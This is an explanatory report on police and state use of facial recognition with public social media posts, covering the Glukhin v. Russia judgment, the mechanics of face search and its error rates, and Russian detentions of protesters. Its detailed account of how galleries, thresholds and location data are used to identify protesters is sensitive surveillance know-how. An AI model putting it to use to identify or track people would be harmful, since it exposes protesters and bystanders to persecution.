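# Facial recognition and state surveillance of public social media posts: documented uses and proposed remedies

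## What does it mean to use public posts for identification?

In August 2019, the Moscow police found photographs and a video on a public channel of the messaging service Telegram, showing a man in the metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a detained activist. The images did not include his name, but the police identified him in less than two days and arrested him within a week of his protest. In *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the police had used facial recognition, partly because the Russian government neither denied it nor offered another explanation for how quickly they had identified him.

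Police forces and security services in several countries now use photographs, video and text that people have posted publicly to establish who someone is, where they are and whom they know. They rely on facial recognition, which compares faces, and on social media monitoring, in which an authority or a contractor systematically collects and analyses posts, accounts and connections. In the Moscow case, an anti-extremism unit came across the pictures during what its report called "monitoring of the Internet", and face search then most likely supplied the name.

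### Basic terms

Facial recognition software compares faces in images to determine whether they belong to the same person. A 2026 briefing by POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, divides the process into three steps. The software finds a face in the picture, converts its features into a numerical template, and scores how similar that template is to others in a database. Because the result is a similarity score, someone has to decide how high it must be to count as a match.

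Facial recognition software can check a single claimed identity, as at a passport gate, or identify a stranger. To identify a stranger, an operator submits a picture of the unknown person, called a probe image, and the system compares it with every face in a gallery, a database of faces usually linked to names or web pages. The operator typically gets back a candidate list ranked by similarity, according to the glossary entry in *Face Recognition*, hosted by NIST, the US standards institute. A search can put somebody at the top of the list even when the unknown person is not in the gallery, and *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) proposes a classifier to detect when this has happened. Identification therefore depends as much on whose faces are in the gallery as on how good the software is.

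The UK Home Office factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) distinguishes searches by when they take place. Retrospective facial recognition works on stored pictures after an event, and British police run more than 25,000 such searches a month on their national database. Live facial recognition compares people passing a camera with a small watchlist of people the police want to find. Some Welsh officers can also use a phone app to photograph a person in front of them and search immediately.

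Galleries built from the web depend on scraping, which the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2023) and other data protection authorities describe as the automated extraction of data from the web. Their joint statement adds that privacy law in most jurisdictions still covers personal information that anyone can look up.

The last term is biometric data. The legal definition, given in *Key data protection concepts* by the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, is personal data that result from specific technical processing of someone's physical or behavioural characteristics and that allow or confirm unique identification. Under a recital to the same law, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Recital 51 UK GDPR*, a photograph meets this definition only once it undergoes such processing. A holiday picture on a public profile is therefore personal data, but it becomes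 biometric data only when someone, rarely the person who posted it, runs it through face-matching software.

### From recognising faces by eye to searching for them

Computers have compared faces since the 1960s, when the American mathematician Woody Bledsoe had one analyse the distances between facial features in photographs. The technology has become good enough to identify passers-by quickly only in recent years, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *How repressive regimes use facial recognition technology*. Before that, police who filmed a demonstration needed somebody who recognised the people in the footage. In Russia, the people police detained days or weeks after a rally were usually public figures, journalists or prominent activists whom officers knew by sight, according to *How the Russian state uses cameras against protesters* (2022), a study by OVD-Info, an independent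 human rights media project. Neural networks removed the need for such personal recognition in the mid-2010s. N-Tech.Lab, a Moscow start-up with fewer than ten employees and four servers, built an algorithm that beat Google's in one test of a 2015 competition. In February 2016 an advertising man used it to launch FindFace, ostensibly a dating service, according to Turovsky's *The end of privacy* (2016). FindFace closed its public site in September 2018 to serve government and business, but successors soon appeared, according to Bellingcat's *Using the New Russian Facial Recognition Site SearchFace* (2019). OVD-Info counted 219 delayed detentions of protesters in 2018 and at least 454 in 2021, many of them of people with no public profile. It attributes the rise to face recognition and the monitoring of social networks, but acknowledges that police files seldom mention the software.

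### How a post exposes someone

A post can supply either the probe image, which shows the person to be identified, or an image in the gallery that the probe is compared against. A remedy that interferes with one use may have no effect on the other.

In the first kind of use, a public post supplies the probe image. Someone publishes a photograph or video of a demonstration, and the police search for a face from it in a gallery that the state already holds. British police compare pictures from social media, among other sources, with photographs taken on arrest. Their national database holds over 16.5 million facial records, according to POST, and in 2024 it emerged that forces had also searched the passport database, which has images of more than 45 million people. OVD-Info found that Russian case files contained protest images from Telegram channels, chats, personal pages and YouTube. The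 police compared these with photographs from state-issued social cards and passports, some of which were no longer valid.

Public posts can supply many of the images used to identify people. Mortensen (2025), in *Sneaking AI through the back door*, found that almost one-third of the images the FBI used to identify participants in the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol came from social media. That figure does not show how many people were identified through facial recognition.

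People can be identified from public posts even if they have never posted anything themselves. If a stranger posts a ten-second video of a protester who has a passport but no social media accounts, that protester is as easy to look up as any other passport holder.

Public posts can also form the gallery, the set of named faces that a system searches. The faces come from people's own profile pictures, and the probe, the image to be identified, can come from a street camera, an officer's phone or elsewhere. FindFace's makers extracted photographs from VKontakte, Russia's most popular social network, computed a set of features for each, and compared them with any snapshot a user uploaded. Before the launch, Turovsky reports, they tested it on stills from the film *The Barber of Siberia* and matched an extra in a white wig in a crowd scene to a picture of him at his dacha. In an experiment that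 Global Voices covered in 2016, the service found accounts for 70 percent of the young people whom a user named Tsvetkov had photographed. FindFace could search only publicly visible pictures, but most users had left theirs public.

The American company Clearview AI has since scraped billions of images from the web into a gallery that police can search, and the probe, the photo they search with, can be private. Unicorn Riot's *DHS Facial Recognition Software Used Against Minnesota 15* (2026) reports that a US federal agent working undercover in a protesters' group chat on the messaging app Signal downloaded a selfie a member had shared there and ran it through Clearview's database. Keeping the selfie off public pages did not protect him, because the search compared it with pictures already on the web.

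It is less clear how much a state with good records of its own needs a gallery of social media photographs. Two specialists interviewed by OVD-Info disagree about Russia. Alexey Shlyapuzhnikov of Transparency International describes a police search system that draws on social networks as well as passport records, and says that more good pictures from different angles make a person easier to recognise. Egor Burkov, who develops recognition algorithms, considers scanning social networks too inconvenient because finding the right account is not trivial and its photographs may show other people. He expects passport photographs to form the core of the database. The case files fit Burkov's account better, although some detained protesters reported that police had used pictures from their social media pages. A scraped gallery is probably most useful when police have no usable official photograph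 of someone, such as a foreigner, or no legal access to the one that exists.

Posts also expose people through text, location and contacts, even when they show no face. OVD-Info found that Russian authorities have treated people who posted about a coming rally as its organisers. In 2022, a record 779 people in Russia faced criminal charges over online comments and posts, according to figures from the rights group Net Freedoms that The Independent published. The background of a picture can reveal where it was taken. In the Moscow case, the police recognised the metro station in the video, then collected camera recordings from it and from two other stations on the man's route.

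Location can also make a face search easier. Another developer, Anton Maltsev, told OVD-Info that phone billing records let police compare a face with the tens of thousands of people who were near a protest instead of with everyone in Moscow. A dated post from the protest site would put its author on that shorter list. A profile often shows friends and relatives too, and a phone holds many more contacts. *Surveillance of the population*, by the EU's asylum agency (EUAA), notes that Russian border officials reportedly check the phones and social media accounts of some citizens who return after a long absence.

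### Who takes part

Police run most of the searches described so far. Turovsky writes that Russian and foreign intelligence services also approached N-Tech.Lab, through intermediary companies that install software at classified sites. Police depend on vendors, such as NEC, Cognitec and Idemia in Britain, and on platforms, which decide how easily outsiders can copy pictures in bulk. VKontakte's open interfaces made FindFace possible.

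Members of the public also search posts, as well as writing them. The FBI used leads from the Sedition Hunters, volunteers who set out to identify the Capitol rioters. Mortensen finds that these volunteers used facial recognition themselves. A presentation by NTechLab, as the Moscow company later styled itself, describes a Russian case as a success story. Two teenagers in St Petersburg set fire to a new building, a hidden camera in the lift filmed their faces, and the video appeared online. Internet users quickly found the boys' VKontakte accounts, along with their home and school, and the details went to the police. The presentation advertises the company's product, but the case shows how police can receive the results of a search that no officer started.

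### What "public" implies

In most of these cases, the material was public and nobody broke into an account to get it. People disagree about what follows from that.

One view is that people who publish a post accept that anyone, including the police, may see it. Social networks let users choose who can see a photograph, and "everyone" includes detectives. On this view, it would be strange to bar an officer investigating a stabbing from a page that any schoolchild can open. Alexander Kabakov, an investor in N-Tech.Lab, gave the corresponding advice in 2016: "be more careful with what you put online". The argument is stronger for protests, because demonstrators want an audience. Quinn Rhodes, in The Skinny's *To Protest & Post* (2026), describes an activist who took up local organising after seeing photographs of friends and others on a march. The law also gives this view some support. The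 EU directive on police data permits the processing of even sensitive data, where strictly necessary, if the person has "manifestly made" them public, and Russian law had a comparable exception. The Strasbourg court treats a person's reasonable expectations as a significant factor when he or she knowingly does something that others may record.

The other view is that a post's visibility does not settle what may be done with it. Someone who visits a profile usually already has a name and sees the face that goes with it. A face index lets a stranger start with a face and find the name, for anyone in the index and at any later date, which is different from having even a great many readers. People also could not have agreed to this in advance. In 2016, Turovsky pointed out that the security services would be able to run the new algorithm on footage of a May 2012 rally on Moscow's Bolotnaya Square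 and find new suspects, a use that nobody had in mind when uploading a profile picture in 2012.

European human rights law tends to support this second view. The European Court of Human Rights holds that private life can extend into public spaces, and that privacy is at stake once someone creates a systematic or permanent record. It quotes Council of Europe guidelines under which authorities may not treat facial recognition on uploaded images as lawful merely because people made those images available.

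The argument from acceptance is strongest for galleries of profile pictures, which people mostly chose to publish themselves. It is much weaker for protest photographs, because the person who posts one is often not the person in it. The Glukhin judgment does not record who put the images on Telegram. Someone who marches down a street accepts being seen by those present, and perhaps by the press, but has no say over whether a stranger uploads a photograph of them, which is legal in Britain. Rhodes posts only pictures of banners and the backs of heads for this reason, and quotes another organiser who has stayed away from protests for fear of being photographed.

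The argument against indexing also applies to ordinary search engines, which keep a lasting index of what people publish, yet few people object when an officer types a name into one. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2024) and its fellow regulators leave search-engine indexing out of their statements on scraping. The objection therefore has to rest on something particular to faces, and the best candidate is permanence. People can abandon a username or delete a page, but a face stays "permanently and irrevocably" linked to a person's identity, according to European Data Protection Board guidelines that the Court cites. The Court's ruling, however, concerned one peaceful protester and a minor offence. It expressly left aside whether facial recognition could be justified in general, so it did not bar police from ever searching for a face from a public post.

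## How does face search turn a photograph into a name?

Software turns each face in a photograph from a public post into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for two pictures of the same person. It does this whether the photograph is the probe image or part of the gallery. A search ranks the gallery faces by how close their embeddings are to the probe's, and a person usually then decides whether one of the candidates matches.

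Face search gets a name from whatever information was stored with the matching picture. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) illustrates this with a gallery in which one face is labeled "Bob on LinkedIn" and another has only a note that an unknown person was seen in London on a certain date. A match with the second picture gives no name, but it links the same unknown person to two places, which is useful to anyone tracking who attends demonstrations.

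### From a face to a list of numbers

A detector first marks each face, so one photograph of a crowd can yield dozens of probe images. The software then locates a few landmarks, typically the eyes, nose and corners of the mouth, and rotates and scales the face until the landmarks sit in standard positions. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018), a well-known published method, uses five landmarks and crops every face to 112 by 112 pixels. Enlarging a face to this size when it was only 30 pixels wide in the original adds no detail.

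A neural network turns the crop into 512 numbers. It helps to think of them as an arrow in a space with 512 dimensions. The software scales all arrows to the same length, so that only their direction matters, and measures how alike two faces are by the cosine of the angle θ between their arrows a and b:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|} = \sum_{k=1}^{512} a_k b_k \quad \text{when } \|a\| = \|b\| = 1$$

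The result is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Two random arrows in so many dimensions are very nearly at right angles, so their result is close to 0.

Training is what makes direction correspond to identity. One of the collections that Deng and colleagues used contains 5.8 million pictures of 85,000 people. During training, each of these people has an arrow of their own, which acts as a centre for their pictures. The training procedure adjusts the network and the centres to reduce this quantity, the ArcFace loss:

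$$L = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\log p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{j\neq y_i} e^{\,s\,[\cos\theta_j-\cos(\theta_{y_i}+m)]}}$$

Here B is the number of pictures in a batch, i is one of those pictures, and y<sub>i</sub> is the person it shows. The angle between the picture's embedding and that person's centre is θ<sub>y<sub>i</sub></sub>, and θ<sub>j</sub> is the angle to the centre of another person j. The scale s, which Deng and colleagues set to 64, magnifies the effect of small differences in angle. The margin m is 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees. The fraction p<sub>i</sub> works like the probability the network assigns to the right person, and the loss approaches zero as p<sub>i</sub> approaches 1.

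The margin makes the training task harder. Suppose a picture lies 40 degrees from its own person's centre and 60 degrees from the only other nearby centre. Without the margin, the fraction would be almost exactly 1 and training would barely move the picture. With the margin, the formula treats the 40 degrees as 69, more than the 60 to the other centre, and the fraction drops to about 0.0002. Training therefore keeps pulling the picture towards its own centre until it is closer to that centre than to the other by more than the margin. In the experiments, the typical angle between a picture and its own centre fell from about 90 degrees to about 30.

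Deng and colleagues then discard the centres and keep the network, which also works on people who were not in the training data. One photograph is therefore enough to add a stranger to a gallery. Computing an embedding took 9 to 15 milliseconds per face. At 9 milliseconds, one machine could process 100 million scraped photographs in a little over ten days.

Vendors disclose little about their networks or training data, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, a 2026 review. They appear to follow the same general steps.

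### Searching millions of faces in seconds

The simplest search compares the probe with every face in the gallery and sorts the scores. For 12 million faces with 512 numbers each, this takes about six billion multiplications, which a modern server can do in roughly a second. ROC (2025), an American vendor, cites a NIST test in which its software searched 12 million records in 1.45 seconds on modest hardware. Clearview AI claims to hold more than 70 billion face images. If search time grew in proportion to the size of the gallery, searching them on the same hardware would take more than two hours.

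Larger galleries therefore need an index that avoids most of the comparisons. NIST describes one kind, a graph that links each embedding to a few similar ones. In a common version, some embeddings also belong to sparser upper layers, where the links cover longer distances. A search starts in the top layer and repeatedly moves to the linked face most similar to the probe. When no linked face is closer, it drops down a layer and continues from the same face. By the bottom layer, it has reached a group of similar faces after checking only a small part of the gallery. The method is called approximate nearest-neighbour search because it occasionally misses the closest face.

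An index can greatly reduce search time. In NIST's *The 2017 IARPA Face Recognition Prize Challenge (FRPC)*, searches using one developer's index took only three times as long when the gallery was 30 times bigger. However, building the index from about 690,000 embeddings took almost 11 hours. NIST also warns that removing one person from such an index may not be simple, which is a practical problem for any law that gives people a right to deletion.

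### Thresholds and false matches

Each product reports similarity scores on its own scale, and the scores are not probabilities. In a June 2026 talk, Patrick Grother of NIST compared two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A 2024 Idemia algorithm scored the pair 6,803.72, and a 2025 Paravision algorithm scored it 0.4118. Both scores were strong matches. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match the photographs.

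To make use of a score, the operator needs a threshold, and each threshold has a false match rate f, the share of comparisons between two different people that the software wrongly accepts. A rate of one in a million sounds safe. But a one-to-many search gives the software a chance to be wrong with every face in the gallery. If the gallery holds N faces, none of them the person sought, then

expected number of false matches = N × f

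chance of at least one false match = 1 − (1 − f)<sup>N</sup>

The table applies these formulas with f at one in a million.

| Faces in the gallery | Expected false matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 (people whose phones were near a protest, say) | 0.05 | 5% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 16.5 million (about the size of the British police database) | 16.5 | almost 100% |
| 100 million | 100 | almost 100% |

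With 100 million faces, the right person, if present, would be one name among about a hundred wrong ones. As the first row shows, phone billing records are so valuable to the police because a shorter list removes most of the false matches before anyone compares a face.

These formulas assume that comparisons are independent, which NIST cautions is wrong for some products. Some vendors adjust scores to suit the gallery, or use indexes that hardly increase false matches as the gallery grows. The best algorithms can also be set to a false match rate far below one in a million, at least on good photographs.

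Reducing the chance of any false match among 100 million faces to 1 percent would require an f of about one in ten billion. A threshold that strict would also miss true matches, because a poor picture of the right person may score no higher than a good picture of a stranger. NIST reported in 2019 that for at least 5 percent of images, the software often ranked the right person first but with a score too low to distinguish true matches from false ones. A threshold that excluded the strangers would have excluded those correct results too. Algorithms have improved since then, but the trade-off remains.

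Operators can also lower the threshold when they dislike the result. Grother gives an example using Clearview's software, in which a search at a threshold of 45 returns nothing, so the user lowers it to 42 and gets two leads with scores of 43.1 and 42.8. At most one of them can be the person in the picture. Amazon and the American Civil Liberties Union also disagreed over the threshold after Amazon's Rekognition software wrongly matched 28 members of the US Congress with police mugshots in a test by the group. The testers had used the default setting of 80 percent, and Amazon replied that it recommended 99 percent for law enforcement.

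Many police searches use no threshold, so the system returns a fixed number of candidates, perhaps eight, however low their scores are. This suits officers who want leads, and the right person will usually be on the list if he or she is in the gallery and the photograph is good. If the person is not in the gallery, the list is just as long and everyone on it is the wrong person. A protester who has kept every photograph offline may therefore escape a search of a scraped gallery, while somebody who looks similar comes under suspicion.

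Human review is supposed to catch such errors, but people are poor at comparing unfamiliar faces. NIST considers leading algorithms far better at it than humans, especially when the reviewer is tired, untrained or short of time. The comparison is also unusually hard because the software has picked the candidates from millions of people for their resemblance to the probe. Reviewers are better than the software at ruling someone out by a small feature, such as a mark that appears in only one picture, and at recognising people they know well. Information from outside the photographs, such as proof that a candidate was abroad that day, is likely to be more useful than a second look at the two faces.

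### What NIST's tests measure

NIST runs the most widely cited independent tests. Developers submit algorithms, which NIST runs on unreleased photographs, so nobody can tune a product to those images. In *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (2018), Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka used a main set of 26.6 million reasonably well-controlled photographs of 12.3 million people.

In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had come first in all the current mugshot searches, including one against 12 million people, and that its errors in matching visa and border photographs had fallen by more than 40 percent since its 2025 entry. The company gave no error rates, but the Federation of American Scientists gives 2025 rates for a smaller NIST gallery of 1.6 million mugshots. At the chosen threshold, the best algorithm returned a false match in about 0.3 percent of searches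 for people who were not in the gallery and missed about 0.05 percent of those who were. The miss rate had fallen fivefold since 2020.

Dividing 0.3 percent by 1.6 million faces gives an implied false match rate of about one in 530 million. If that rate held for a gallery of 100 million, roughly one in six searches for someone who isn't in it would produce a false match. That is far better than a hundred false matches in every search, and it makes a national or scraped gallery look quite usable, as long as the probe photo is as good as a mugshot.

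Face search produces false matches more often for some groups than for others. To measure the difference in one-to-many searches, NIST built a gallery of 727,975 border-crossing photographs of about 350,000 adults and searched it with 858,098 higher-quality photographs of the kind people submit with applications. It sorted people by sex and by region of birth (East Asia, South Asia, West Africa or Eastern Europe). With one algorithm, searches for East Asian women produced false matches about 200 times as often as searches for Eastern European women. The gallery held 3.4 times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, which explains only a small part of the gap. With a different algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women, so the disparity depends heavily on which product an agency buys.

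Accuracy also varies with age. The Federation of American Scientists cites NIST's one-to-one tests, which compare two photographs at a time. For the leading algorithm in March 2025, the false match rate was about one in 15,000 for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 and about one in 50 for West African women over 65. Averaged over the ten best algorithms, the rate was 23 times higher for West Africans than for Eastern Europeans, 4.6 times higher for women than for men, and 2.9 times higher for people over 65 than for those aged 20 to 35. Small groups and mislabelled visa photographs could inflate some of these ratios. The chief scientist of one leading vendor told the Federation that in practice he sees only about a 1.5-fold difference between racial groups.

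A simple example from NIST shows how such differences affect a search. A gallery holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men, and the false match rate is one in 100,000 between women and one in ten million between men. Searching the gallery for a woman who is not in it then yields 0.2 false matches on average, 25 times the 0.008 for a man, even though women make up only a fifth of the gallery. Using one threshold for everyone therefore exposes some groups to far more false suspicion. NIST advises operators to set the threshold for the group with the most false matches, although this means missing more true matches in other groups.

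### Protest photographs

NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) attributes its low error rates to mostly excellent mugshots of cooperative people, taken with an attendant present. Protest pictures seldom meet that standard. Error rates rise even when people stand still in front of a kiosk camera. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the best mugshot algorithm missed about one person in 30, instead of one in 500, when it compared kiosk pictures with a gallery of visa photographs.

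Turning away from the camera offers less protection than it once did. Grother placed his own 2004 portrait in a gallery with 12 million other people and searched for it with ten recent algorithms. Searches using photographs from other years, including one in full profile taken ten years later and one in shadow, still returned the portrait first with a high score. Other photographs remain difficult, and a search using one of them did not return the portrait among the first 50 candidates. The photographs are all of one man, so they can't provide an error rate, but they show that a photograph in profile can be enough to find a match.

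Blurry or tiny images of faces cause more misses, and they can also produce false matches. NIST found that very small faces, such as one of 32 by 24 pixels from ordinary video, can get high similarity scores even when they belong to different people. Turning the head also raises both kinds of error. A bad picture may therefore fail to identify the protester and still lead police to somebody else. Wrongful arrests in the United States have followed searches with images of this kind.

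Masks hide much of the face that the software compares. Mugshots cannot be used to measure the effect because people do not wear masks in them. Apple puts the chance of a false match with Face ID, its phone lock, at about one in a million. It warns that the chance is higher for twins, lookalike siblings and children under 13, and that using Face ID with a mask raises it further for these groups. Unlocking a phone is a one-to-one check, but the same loss of detail should make lookalikes harder to tell apart in a search. A mask probably gives its wearer some protection but somewhat raises the risk that someone else is misidentified.

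Video can help the police, since a ten-second clip contains some 250 frames and a single clear one may suffice. Software can also combine frames, as Deng and colleagues do by averaging the embeddings from all the frames of a video. An old gallery photograph can make a match harder, especially for young people. NIST measured miss rates of 15.5 percent for women and 22.3 percent for men with a 2024 Clearview AI algorithm when the gallery photograph dated from their early teens and the probe was taken ten years later.

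No test has yet measured how often searches of real protest images succeed or go wrong. Researchers would need a large collection of poor photographs of people whose identities they already knew, and the Federation of American Scientists says none exists. It expects errors to be many orders of magnitude more common in the worst conditions than in controlled ones. Critics have faulted NIST for testing on unrealistically good pictures. NIST acknowledges that its images do not cover every defect, but replies that large differences in false matches between groups appear even with good photographs, so poor quality cannot be the only cause.

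Benchmark results also leave out the conditions of use. Developers choose whether to submit their software for testing, and an agency may run a version several years older than the one that scored best. Its officers choose the threshold, the gallery and how much corroboration they want before an arrest. In Russia, case files seldom mention the software, so outsiders cannot count the mistakes.

### Search engines open to anyone

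Members of the public can run a face search too. PimEyes, which two programmers in Poland founded in 2017, takes an uploaded photograph and searches the web for the same face. According to Michigan Public (2023), it finds pictures that people did not know existed, such as ones that show them in the background at a restaurant or concert. Some of its results show the wrong person. The company's own description, in Biometric Update's *PimEyes Biometrics News*, presents the site as a way to protect one's privacy and calls it "available for everyone". Grother also lists Eyematch.ai and Lenso.ai among such services.

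PimEyes returns pictures and web addresses, so the user still has to find a name on the page where a picture appeared. A staff list or a local news story will often provide one. Tools for Humans' *PimEyes review* (2023, updated March 2026) says a suitable subscription costs $29.99 a month and advises readers who want social media coverage to look elsewhere. If that is right, PimEyes may not find a social media profile picture unless it also appears somewhere else, such as on an employer's website.

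This means more people might identify the marchers in a photograph posted online. An employer, a hostile neighbour or a foreign security service with no access to national passport records can search for a face by paying for a subscription. Rules that bind only the police would not cover these searches.

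## How have Russia and Iran used posted images against protesters?

The best publicly documented case of police using a posted picture to make an arrest is that of Nikolay Glukhin, who protested in Moscow with a cardboard figure. Russian monitoring groups have counted hundreds of related detentions, but most seem to have relied on the city's cameras rather than posted pictures. For Iran, journalists have published leaked contracts for Russian face-search software but have not documented an arrest that began with a post.

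### The Glukhin case, day by day

Glukhin's figure represented Konstantin Kotov, an activist whom the police had arrested on 12 August 2019 for repeatedly breaking the rules on public events. On 23 August Glukhin carried the figure through the metro with a banner saying that Kotov faced up to five years in prison for peaceful protests. Most of what outsiders know about the following week comes from police reports, which the European Court of Human Rights summarises in *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023). The table separates the undisputed record from Glukhin's own account.

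| Date in 2019 | What the record shows | What Glukhin alleged |
|---|---|---|
| 24 August | The metro's anti-extremism police report finding a photograph during "monitoring of the Internet". They take screenshots of a public Telegram channel and obtain recordings from two metro stations. | |
| 26 August | Officers report that "operational-search activities", which they do not describe, have given them his name and home address. | Officers ran the Telegram images through facial recognition. |
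| 27 August | Officers watch the station recordings and print stills of him. | |
| 30 August | Police arrest him and charge him with an administrative offence. | Police came to his home at about 10 a.m., arrested him at a metro station an hour later, and told him that the metro's facial recognition cameras had identified him. |
| 2–5 September | Officers request twenty minutes of footage from 22 cameras at a third station, and watch it. | |

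Officers had his name by 26 August but did not watch the station recordings until the next day, so the name, and therefore the probe image, probably came from the Telegram post. The judgment does not identify the gallery.

Russian law lets a person demonstrate alone without notifying the authorities, unless they use a "quickly (de)assembled object". On 23 September a Moscow district court decided that the cardboard figure was such an object because it had a prop to hold it up. The court relied partly on the Telegram screenshots and fined Glukhin 20,000 roubles (about €283), the highest fine available. Glukhin appealed, arguing that police may carry out operational-search activities only to investigate crimes. The Moscow City Court upheld the conviction in October and considered it irrelevant that he had been peaceful.

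### Why the judges concluded that police had used face search

No police document in Glukhin's case mentions facial recognition. Russian law did not require officers to record a face search or tell the person about it, so Glukhin could hardly have proved that one took place. The European Court of Human Rights asked the Russian government whether one had, but the government did not comment.

The judges considered the identification and the arrest separately. On the identification, they considered how quickly police had identified Glukhin, the government's silence, and the fact that Russian courts had dismissed his complaint about police methods without examining it. They also considered OVD-Info's report on many other protesters whom police had apparently found this way.

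The judges' evidence that police used live facial recognition to arrest Glukhin came from his account of what the officers told him and from the government's own defence. The government had cited a 2017 decree as part of the legal basis for the police's actions. The decree requires metro stations with the highest security rating to have video systems that can identify "target persons". The judges took this citation as an implicit acknowledgement that police had used the technology.

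The conclusion about the Telegram images is persuasive because the government knew how its police had found Glukhin and could easily have said so. Still, an officer, an informer or a reader of the channel could have recognised him within two days.

The evidence for live recognition is weaker. Live recognition depends on a watchlist, and the government told the Court that Glukhin was not on any list of wanted persons. But a later case shows that police could watch for people not wanted for a crime. In February 2021 they detained Vladimir Zalishchak, a municipal deputy, at a Moscow metro station over a rally ten days earlier. According to the police report, which OVD-Info quotes, a recognition system at the ticket barrier had picked him out as someone "monitored" for breaking the rules on protests.

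### What the Court decided

In July 2023 the judges unanimously found that Russia had violated Glukhin's freedom of expression, under Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, and his right to respect for private life, under Article 8.

Judges at the European Court of Human Rights doubted that anyone could have foreseen that the rule about objects would apply to a cardboard figure, but they decided the freedom of expression claim on other grounds. Glukhin had only failed to give notice. He had not blocked traffic, damaged property or endangered anyone, and the Russian courts had considered only the need to punish a breach of the rules.

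On the right to private life, the judges agreed with Glukhin that police may use operational-search powers only for crimes. Other laws gave the police some legal basis, but the judges had "strong doubts" about the quality of those laws. Russian law allowed the processing of biometric data "in connection with the administration of justice", without limiting the kinds of case or the people police could target. The government also did not point to any procedure for authorising or supervising a search.

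The judges decided the case on whether the police had needed to use facial recognition. They considered it particularly intrusive, so they required a high level of justification for using it on the Telegram images and the highest level for using it live. The data also revealed Glukhin's political opinions, which called for extra protection. Since the offence was minor and the protest peaceful, the judges found no "pressing social need" for either use.

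The Court awarded Glukhin €9,800 in damages and €6,400 in costs. Russia had ceased to be a party to the Convention on 16 September 2022, but the Court could still rule on events before that date. The Russian government had stopped communicating with the Court about the case in March 2022. Russia has since refused to comply with such rulings, according to OVD-Info's *The stalker state* (2023). Protesters whom Russian police have found by face search since September 2022 cannot take a new complaint to the Court.

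### Detentions after the event

Glukhin's arrest was an early example of what OVD-Info calls "post factum" detention. The group counted 219 cases across 39 regions in 2018, usually with one or two people detained per event. In the second half of 2020, police in the Khabarovsk region detained 121 people after protests over the governor's arrest, almost twice as many as at the protests themselves. The practice then spread to Moscow. OVD-Info links 363 of at least 454 cases nationwide in 2021 to rallies on 21 April in support of Alexei Navalny, the jailed opposition leader. The Moscow police largely left the marchers alone that day but began visiting them at home a few days later.

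These figures are for detentions, and in most of those cases OVD-Info could only infer that police had used face search. It found just six first-instance rulings from 2021 under the main article on rallies that mentioned such technology. In four of those rulings, only the defence used the term "face recognition".

Other files contain indirect signs of facial recognition. A police report on Dmitry Ivanov, who ran a protest channel on Telegram, included a similarity score of 77.87 percent and the name of an algorithm, although Ivanov wore a medical mask. Seven more rulings mentioned PARSIV, a Moscow system for searching video archives. In another case, an anti-extremism officer testified that the city's information technology department had sent footage of the April rally with a list of potential protesters.

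Ekaterina Abashina, a lawyer with the digital rights group Roskomsvoboda, told OVD-Info that no rule sets a minimum similarity score for police to act on a match. Some of the matches were doubtful. Of 164 people who contacted OVD-Info after the April rallies, police released 33 without charge, in some cases because officers could not tell whether the detainee was the person in the pictures. Police took one man off a train, failed to identify him from four videos, and let him go after he signed a statement that he had not been at the rally. Judges also returned ten cases to the police and closed six in the first half of 2021. One judge wrote that the footage showed only that "passers-by are walking on the sidewalk" and that nothing connected any of them to the accused.

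The Moscow City Court, by contrast, accepted the practice. It reasoned that the city's software does not process personal data because it only compares two images, and a police officer, who has the name, identifies the person. The argument is weak because the images are compared to establish who someone is, and Russian law defines biometric data by that purpose.

### Where the pictures came from

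OVD-Info traced some of the passport photographs in the case files to police databases, including a search system called Pathfinder-M and another that holds data on invalid passports. Police had also photographed many protesters at police stations since at least 2012. Those pictures would be useful for face searches, but the group found no documented case of police using them that way, and only 16 of the 164 people had been photographed during an earlier detention. Its only evidence that police used pictures from social networks was detainees' statements.

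The court files include posted images used for comparison, but city cameras supplied more of the evidence. Reuters reviewed more than 2,000 Moscow court cases and found that cameras had played an important part in the arrests of hundreds of protesters. In most of the cases that relied on surveillance, police used footage from the city's information technology department. Several files mention a facial recognition algorithm directly, and some describe a comparison between passport photographs and camera images. Police in central Moscow could therefore probably have identified many marchers without posted pictures. Posts matter more where there are few cameras, and a human rights lawyer told the EUAA that poorer Russian regions have much less surveillance equipment.

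In some cases it is hard to tell which kind of image police used. In the days after Navalny's funeral on 1 March 2024, Russian police detained several mourners they had reportedly identified from surveillance footage or from videos of the memorial posted online.

Such posts may also be easier to find than they were in 2019. In February 2023 Roskomnadzor, the Russian communications regulator, launched Oculus, a system that searches images, videos and channels for banned content. Its stated purpose does not include recognising faces. OVD-Info's *Human Rights and New Technology in Russia* (2023), written with Roskomsvoboda, raises the possibility that the authorities will use Oculus to punish individuals as well as to block content.

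### Detentions before the event

In 2022 police began using Sphere, the Moscow metro's facial recognition system, to stop people preemptively on public holidays and other days when the authorities expected protests. Most had previously faced charges over protests or over "discrediting" the armed forces. Others had only registered on an opposition website or attended a forum on democracy. Officers usually took the people they stopped to a police station for a warning.

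OVD-Info counted 141 of these preventive detentions in 2022. Reuters dates 37 of them to Victory Day on 9 May and 43 to Russia Day on 12 June. Reuters also interviewed 29 people whom police had stopped in the metro. Officers had indicated to all but one of the 29 that biometrics had identified them, according to Biometric Update's *Russia allegedly using facial recognition to preventatively detain protesters*.

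These cases are better documented than the 2021 detentions. In a reply about one detention on 23 September 2022, the police said they had detained the person because Sphere had identified them as a participant in mass events. According to court papers in another case, an officer received an alert from a Sphere operator at 19:44 on 30 September and had detained the man on the platform by 19:46.

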